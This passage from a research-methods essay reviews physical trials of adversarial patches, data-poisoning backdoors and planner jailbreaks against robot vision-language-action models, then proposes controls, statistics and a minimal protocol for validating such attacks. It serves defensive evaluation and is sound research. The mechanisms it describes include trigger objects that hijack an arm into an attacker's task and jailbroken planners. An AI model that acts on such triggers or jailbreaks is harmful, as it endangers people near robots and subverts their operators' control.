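Huang and colleagues did not report physical trials of an unpoisoned model with the extra cup in view, so some of the 72 failures may have come from clutter or the arm's normal mistakes. Those causes are much less likely to explain the 46 completed substitute tasks. Huang and colleagues also describe the trigger only as "an additional blue cup", so it isn't clear whether it had the optimised surface that accounted for most of the attack's advantage in simulation. If it was an ordinary cup, two poisoned demonstrations per task were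 enough without an optimised surface. If it was optimised, the attacker would also have to make the cup and get it onto the table.

Both attacks need earlier access to training, so the results show only what a compromised model can do on a real arm. A person with a printed patch might not be able to make an uncompromised VLA do the same.

### Robots that choose from ready-made skills

Some robots use a language model only as a planner. The model reads the request and picks skills from a list, such as "go to the table" or "pick up the cup", and separate software carries them out. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* mentions earlier work that used jailbreaks to expose weaknesses in how robots run by language models follow instructions in the physical world.

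An attacker has a much easier job with such a robot than with a VLA. Suppose the planner has 20 skills and a task takes four of them. There are then

20⁴ = 160,000

possible plans, compared with about 7 × 10¹⁶ possible actions at every single step for OpenVLA. More importantly, almost every skill on the list is already a competent movement. If the attacker gets the planner to write "pick up the chicken" and then "put it in the bin", the software for each skill works out how to reach, grasp and release. The attacker doesn't have to correct the path as the arm moves or keep an altered image working from every new angle.

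The attack also uses text, which language models have learned to follow, so existing jailbreak methods apply fairly directly. A planner's output only has to name the right skill and object, so small differences in wording may not matter, whereas a VLA has to output numbers that suit the exact position of the robot's hand.

Demonstrations on robots with planners are therefore not evidence that an attacker can steer a VLA's movements. This includes the MuTRAP attack, which a group at Binghamton University demonstrated in October 2026. Such demonstrations can still reveal a serious danger, because people around the robot face the same risk whether the attacker changed a plan or a stream of movements.

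Even after the planner has accepted the attacker's plan, the physical task can fail. If each of four skills works 90% of the time and the failures are independent, the robot completes the plan in

0.9⁴ ≈ 66% of trials.

A fair test would record both how often the planner chose the attacker's plan and how often the robot completed it. The first figure measures how well the attack works, while the second also depends on the quality of the robot's skills.

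The list of skills also helps the defender. The attacker can't use a skill that isn't on it, and ordinary software can check a named action before the robot moves. For instance, it could require confirmation before the robot puts food in the bin. Checking a VLA is harder because a single movement of a few millimetres doesn't reveal the task it belongs to.

The distinction is not always sharp. π0.5 generates subtasks before it moves, and an attack on those subtasks would resemble an attack on a planner. But a trained model would still produce the movements, and no fixed list of approved skills would limit them.

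### The physical trials compared

The table covers arms that had to handle objects, so it leaves out the reaching policy that Lee and colleagues tested. "Not reported" means the researchers give no figure for that test.

| Attack | Robot and model | Attacked trials | Proper task completed without attack | Result under attack | Control shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, Wang and colleagues | UR10e, probably OpenVLA | 100 over three tasks | Not reported | Over 43% attack success, probably failures | Failure, size of effect unclear |
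| Forced-value patch, Li and colleagues | Franka, π0-FAST | 200, for each attack or in total | Not reported | 42.5% failed | Failure, possibly no effect |
| Patch from opening frames, *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* | ROKAE, OpenVLA | 50 for each of two tasks | 72% and 58% | 88% and 92% failed | Failure |
| Textured ball, *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* | Aloha, RDT and π0 | Not reported | 43% and 60% | 82% and 72% failed | Failure |
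| Natural-looking patch, Han and colleagues | Franka, model not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Arm stopped while patch was in view | A stopped arm, shown in pictures |
| Gripper backdoor, Li and colleagues | Franka, π0-FAST | 200, for each attack or in total | Not reported | 20% | One movement |
| Backdoor, Zhang and colleagues | FANUC and xArm 6, small policy | 40 | 37 of 40 | Object dropped in 36 of 40 | One movement |
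| BackdoorVLA, Li and colleagues | Franka, π0-FAST | 200, for each attack or in total | 60% | 50% completed the attacker's task | A short substitute task |
| Backdoor, Huang and colleagues | AgileX PiPER, π0.5 | 80 | 48 of 80 | 46 of 80 completed the attacker's task | A short substitute task |

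## What would a validated real-world result require?

To claim that an attack can make real robots carry out a task the attacker chose, researchers have to show that a robot did the task and that the attack caused it. They also need enough trials to rule out luck, and enough variety in their tests to draw conclusions about robots outside their own laboratory.

Part of this standard already exists. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2024) sets out good practice for testing learned policies on physical robots. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026), a survey of robots with multi-fingered hands, works out how many trials different claims need. Neither covers attacks. Attack researchers have added some controls, mostly in simulation. The other requirements in the table are inferences from the weaknesses of the physical trials so far.

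| Requirement | Wrong conclusion it prevents | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Write down the attacker's task and its success test in advance | An odd result was the intended one | Guidance, extended to the attacker's task |
| Report target completion beside failure | A broken robot is a controlled robot | Attack research |
| Score each stage | A near miss and no effect are the same | Guidance |
| Use scorers who do not know the condition | The robot did what the scorer expected | Guidance |
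| Alternate the conditions in matched scenes | A change in the room was the attack's effect | Guidance |
| Run trials with no attack | The robot's usual mistakes were the attack's effect | Attack research |
| Run trials with a harmless patch, or show the trigger to a clean model | The attack caused what any unfamiliar object would cause | Attack research |
| Ask plainly for the attacker's task | A robot that lacks the skill is resisting the attack | Attack research |
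| Test several targets | The robot's habit was the attacker's choice | Inference |
| Give counts and intervals | A rate from a few trials is precise | Guidance |
| Use new scenes and objects | Success in one scene means success in others | Guidance |
| Test realistic access, machine limits and defences | A laboratory result applies to a deployed robot | Inference |
| Have another group repeat the test | One laboratory's result is general | Inference |

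### Did the robot do the attacker's task?

Even people who work with a robot can disagree about whether it succeeded. Three researchers who wrote the 2024 guidance watched a robot pour ice from a cup into a sink, hesitate for a few seconds, then put the cup on the table and tip it over. Two of them called the run a failure and the third called it a success. Kress-Gazit and colleagues recommend that the person who designed the behaviour write detailed success criteria beforehand and that someone else score the runs, because this makes ambiguous wording easier to notice.

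An attack needs separate success criteria for the user's task and the attacker's. A good test is whether the chicken is in the bin, and the gripper has let go of it, within a minute of the start. "The robot moves the chicken" is too loose, since an arm that knocks the chicken off the table would pass. In simulation, Huang and colleagues required the trigger object to rest within 5.2 centimetres of the plate's centre, touching the plate but not the table or the gripper, and to stay almost still for 12 consecutive steps. On a real table, an overhead camera could check most of this.

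Recording only whether the robot finished a task doesn't show how far it got. Kress-Gazit and colleagues tested a policy that completed a pancake task in only 4 of 23 runs, but it picked up both spatulas and flipped the pancake in all 23. Huang and colleagues counted completed stages in simulation but report no such counts for their real arm, so it is unclear what went wrong in the 26 physical trials where the robot completed neither task. The robot may have fumbled the attacker's cup, which would probably be a problem with the arm, or turned back to the user's bowl, which would mean the attack was too weak.

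Stage scores need measurable thresholds as well. Abuelsamen argues that another laboratory can rerun a test that specifies a distance and a duration, but not one that depends on a scorer's judgement. Researchers should keep stage scores separate from the completion rate so that partial progress doesn't count as task substitution.

Scorers who know which runs are attacked may see what they expect. *The Gaussian Is Enough* (2026), which compares ways of training robot policies, describes a procedure that prevents this. For each starting arrangement, the researchers run every version of the policy in random order before moving to the next, and the operator doesn't know which version is running.

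Blinding the operator works well for a backdoor, because the table looks the same whether the model is poisoned or clean. A patch is harder to conceal, since somebody has to put it in view. But the operator doesn't have to know whether the pattern is the attack or a harmless one, and a second person can score the runs from video with the patch blanked out.

### Did the attack cause it?

A real-world test needs a baseline failure rate measured without the attack. Li and colleagues measured a 42.5% failure rate with a printed patch but don't report a baseline, so their figure doesn't show how much the patch contributed. If the ordinary model failed 40% of the time without the patch, as their backdoored models did with no trigger present, the patch added only 2.5 percentage points, and researchers would need about 6,000 trials in each condition for an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small.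 If the ordinary model failed only 10% of the time, the patch added 32.5 percentage points.

The baseline has to be measured on the same physical robot, because a simulated baseline can be badly wrong. Abuelsamen cites a policy that succeeded in 6 of 50 simulated trials and 47 of 50 real trials of the same task.

The baseline should also come from the same session as the attacked trials. Kress-Gazit and colleagues tested a shirt-folding policy that succeeded in 13 of 20 runs. After the laboratory was reorganised, the policy failed all eight runs from the same starting arrangements. If the first runs had been the baseline and the later ones the attacked trials, a harmless sticker would have looked like a highly effective attack. They recommend alternating the conditions within one session and using image overlays or marks on the table to put objects back in the same places.

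Researchers also need to test an unoptimised patch for comparison, because its effect differs widely between models. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning*, tested three models with such a patch in simulation. The failure rate, averaged over the four LIBERO suites, rose from 23% to 50% for OpenVLA, from 3% to 20% for OpenVLA-OFT and from 14% to 19% for π0.

The design of the harmless patch matters too. Han and colleagues' harmless patch raised OpenVLA's failure rate by 16 points, compared with 26 in the tests by Zhang, Yin and colleagues. Size also matters, since Han and colleagues' attack patch caused failure in 77% of runs when it covered 2% of the image and in 99% when it covered 5%. A harmless patch should therefore match the attack patch in size, position and material. A shuffled version of the attack patch would also match its colours.

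Zhang, Yin and colleagues also tested a printed attack patch on a PiPER arm, running 100 trials of each of three tasks in every condition. They varied the objects' starting positions and the camera's angle and distance, and randomised the order of the trials. The patch lowered the average success rate from 72% to 23%. This is one of the most careful physical tests of disruption. However, they give no success rate for a harmless patch on the real arm, so the attack pattern itself may account for less than the full 49-point drop.

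For a backdoor, the equivalent control is to show the trigger object to a model without the backdoor. Huang and colleagues did this in simulation with four models on four suites. With the object in view, OpenVLA failed about nine percentage points more often than in published tests without it, so the object alone may have caused some failures. None of the four models completed the attacker's task.

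An apparent success could also come from a default behavior the model learned in training. A model that has mostly learned to put things on plates might put the nearest object on a plate whenever its input is confusing. If the attacker's chosen task is to put a cup on a plate, this default would look like the attacker controlling the robot. Testing two targets in the same scene helps rule this out. If one version of the attack makes the robot put the chicken in the bin and another makes it put the chicken on the plate, a single default behavior can't explain both results.

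On real arms, Huang and colleagues used only one target, and Li and colleagues used two but averaged the results. Li and colleagues could have given stronger evidence without extra trials by reporting a separate rate for each target and counting how often each model did the other model's task.

### How many trials are enough?

Physical tests usually involve few trials. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) says robot manipulation tests are usually limited to 10 to 60 trials, and that researchers often don't report whether their comparisons are statistically valid. In Abuelsamen's survey, the most common number of trials per task or condition was ten, and 19 of the 89 papers with physical experiments didn't report a number.

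A confidence interval shows how much uncertainty a small test leaves. Abuelsamen recommends the Wilson interval, which still works when every trial succeeds or every trial fails. For s successes in n trials, its two ends are

(2s + z² ± z × √(4s(1 − s/n) + z²)) ÷ (2(n + z²))

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. An interval calculated this way will contain the true rate in about 95% of experiments. For the 46 substitute tasks that Huang and colleagues' robot completed in 80 trials, the formula gives

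(95.84 ± 17.75) ÷ 167.68 = 0.47 to 0.68

The table applies it to other results. Li and colleagues' 42.5% appears twice because their number of trials is unclear.

| Result | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 9 of 9 | 100% | 70% to 100% |
| 46 of 80 | 57.5% | 47% to 68% |
| 17 of 40 | 42.5% | 29% to 58% |
| 85 of 200 | 42.5% | 36% to 49% |

Nine successes in nine trials look perfect, but the attack could still fail three times in ten. Both intervals for the 42.5% include 40%.

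Intervals also help readers avoid overinterpreting small differences. Huang and colleagues' attack succeeded in 8 of 20 trials on one task and 14 of 20 on another. The intervals are 22% to 61% and 48% to 85%, so the trials are weak evidence that the second task was easier to hijack.

The formula assumes independent trials, but repeated runs of one scene are not independent evidence about other scenes. Kress-Gazit and colleagues ran two shirt-folding policies five times from each of five starting arrangements. Both policies succeeded every time from three of the arrangements and mostly failed from another, so their overall success rates, 72% and 80%, depended heavily on which arrangements the researchers picked. More runs from the same five arrangements would have given a more precise average for those five but revealed little about other arrangements.

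A standard formula from survey statistics estimates how much information repeated trials lose:

effective number of trials = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of trials per scene, and ρ measures how similar the results are within a scene. ρ is 0 if the scene makes no difference and 1 if every run of a scene ends the same way. Suppose ρ is 0.5 and researchers can run 100 trials. Twenty runs in each of five scenes are equivalent to about 10 independent trials, while two runs in each of 50 scenes are equivalent to about 67. If ρ is 1, nine successes in one scene count as a single success, and the interval widens to between 21% and 100%.

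Repeated runs may be especially misleading when the attack uses a patch. If the patch and camera stay where they are, every run starts with the pattern at the same angle, distance and brightness, and the attacker may have found one of the few positions where the patch works.

Abuelsamen calculates that about 100 trials are enough to estimate one success rate to within ten percentage points. For claims about unfamiliar objects, the number of objects matters more than the number of trials. Twenty objects with five trials each are enough for a first look, but an estimate to within ten points needs 93 objects.

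### Would it work outside the laboratory?

The conditions researchers vary in a test limit what they can conclude from it. If they move the objects between trials, they can claim that the attack works for other placements, but not in other light or on another arm. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested new environments or object arrangements. A claim about VLAs in general would require tests on several models and robots.

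Research on road vehicles shows why a test should include the whole machine. *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017) tested altered stop signs with a camera in an approaching car. The object detector read the signs correctly in most frames, whether the alterations were easy or hard to see. An attack that worked at one distance and angle often failed at others.

*Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023) tested whether fooling a detector changes what the whole car does, for example by causing a collision or a traffic violation. None of the earlier attacks it tested had any such effect in closed-loop driving. The paper's redesigned attack, which took the whole driving system into account, affected the car significantly more. So fooling one component doesn't show that the whole machine is vulnerable, though better attacks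 may still succeed where existing ones have failed.

A VLA outputs the robot's movements directly, so a physical trial with an arm tests more of the robot's system than a trial of a sign detector tests of a car's. But a deployed robot may have parts that a laboratory arm lacks, such as a controller that limits speed and force, a fence around its workspace or a second camera. Researchers should therefore run the attack with the limits the robot would have at work and record which runs those limits interrupt.

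The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, could guide the choice of limits. It covers the safety of the machine and its installation, so compliance wouldn't show that a trained model can resist an attack.

The test should also give the attacker only the access a real attacker would have. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* moves towards this by limiting the attacker to the opening frames of a run. But its method still needs information from inside the model, so its results don't apply to a hosted model that returns only actions. Physical access also matters, since a large patch facing the camera is harder to place unnoticed than a sticker on a mug.

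A test should include any defences the robot would normally have and let the attacker adapt to them. Zhang, Yin and colleagues retrained OpenVLA's vision encoder so that the model kept attending to the relevant parts of the image. In simulation, they optimised their patch again to beat the retrained model, but that model's failure rate was only 29%, compared with 100% for the undefended model. On the real arm, the defence raised the robot's success rate under attack from 23% to 65%, but they used the same printed patch against both models, so an attacker who knew about the defence might do better.

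A second group should then repeat the test with its own robot arm. Repeat tests can give very different results even in simulation, as happened when Fu and colleagues reran Wang and colleagues' attack. A physical result also depends on the camera, the gripper and the room.

### Testing and publishing safely

Researchers can test a dangerous task without the real hazard by using a substitute that looks and weighs about the same, such as a foam knife or an empty chemical bottle, or by disconnecting a stove's power. People should stay out of the arm's reach, with one person at the emergency stop. Even tests with harmless objects need these precautions, since the arm crashed into a rubbish bin in Li and colleagues' trials.

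Emergency stops also affect the results. If an operator stops the arm on its way to the bin, a run that might have been completed counts as a failure, and a nervous operator will stop more runs. The team should decide beforehand when to stop a run, and should report stopped runs as a separate outcome.

Publishing an attack's code, as Huang and colleagues have done, helps other groups repeat the work but could also help an attacker. In software security, researchers usually tell the developer first and allow time for a repair. For a robot, they may also need to tell the manufacturer and whoever maintains the training data. They can publish the success criteria, controls, trial counts and videos, and share a working adversarial patch or poisoned dataset only with groups that are repeating the test. Waiting for a repair achieves less when the model's weights are public, because a corrected version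 doesn't replace the copies people have already downloaded. Warning users is then more urgent.

### A smaller test

The obvious objection is that this would require too much physical testing. Abuelsamen's full protocol would need 942 physical trials to compare two policies on three tasks. That is about 16 hours at one minute per trial, before repairs and scoring, and nobody has run it. A protocol for attacks would also need extra controls. Large laboratories might manage this, but small groups, which do much of the attack research, might stop testing on real robots.

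Security researchers could also object that a single working attack proves a vulnerability, which is partly right. If the experimenters chose a specific task for the attacker in advance, a few completions are good evidence that the attack can work, because a robot rarely does such a task by accident. Many trials are necessary only to estimate how often the attack works or to show that it works in many settings.

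For the same reason, a test of target completion can be much smaller than a test of failure. Abuelsamen calculates that detecting a 20-point difference between two success rates takes 57 matched pairs of trials. An unattacked robot's rate of completing the attacker's task should be close to zero, so even a few completions stand out. For example, a robot might complete the attacker's task in 6 of 20 scenes with the attack and in none of the same scenes with a harmless patch. If the attack made no difference, a result this one-sided would occur only about 3% of the time. An attack that works half the time would produce at least six completions in about 98% of such tests.

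A minimum protocol could therefore run each of five conditions once in each of 20 table arrangements that vary in object positions and lighting.

| Condition | What it shows | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| No attack, user's task | How often the robot normally fails | 20 |
| No attack, plain request for one of the attacker's two tasks | Whether the robot can do them | 20, ten for each task |
| Harmless patch, or trigger shown to a clean model | The effect of an unfamiliar object | 20 |
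| Attack aimed at the first task | Target completion and failure | 20 |
| Attack aimed at the second task | Whether the result follows the attacker's choice | 20 |

The researchers would write down both targets and the success criteria first, randomise the order within each arrangement and have someone else score the videos. They would publish the result of every trial, stage by stage. At three minutes per trial, including the time to reset the table, the 100 trials would take five hours. Huang and colleagues used 240 trials in their physical experiment.

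Such a small test can show that the attack made this robot do a task the attacker chose, in more than one arrangement. It can't give a precise success rate, since 10 completions in 20 trials give an interval of 30% to 70%. It also provides little evidence about other robots, deployed machines or defended models. A group with time for more trials should add new arrangements and objects before repeating the old ones.
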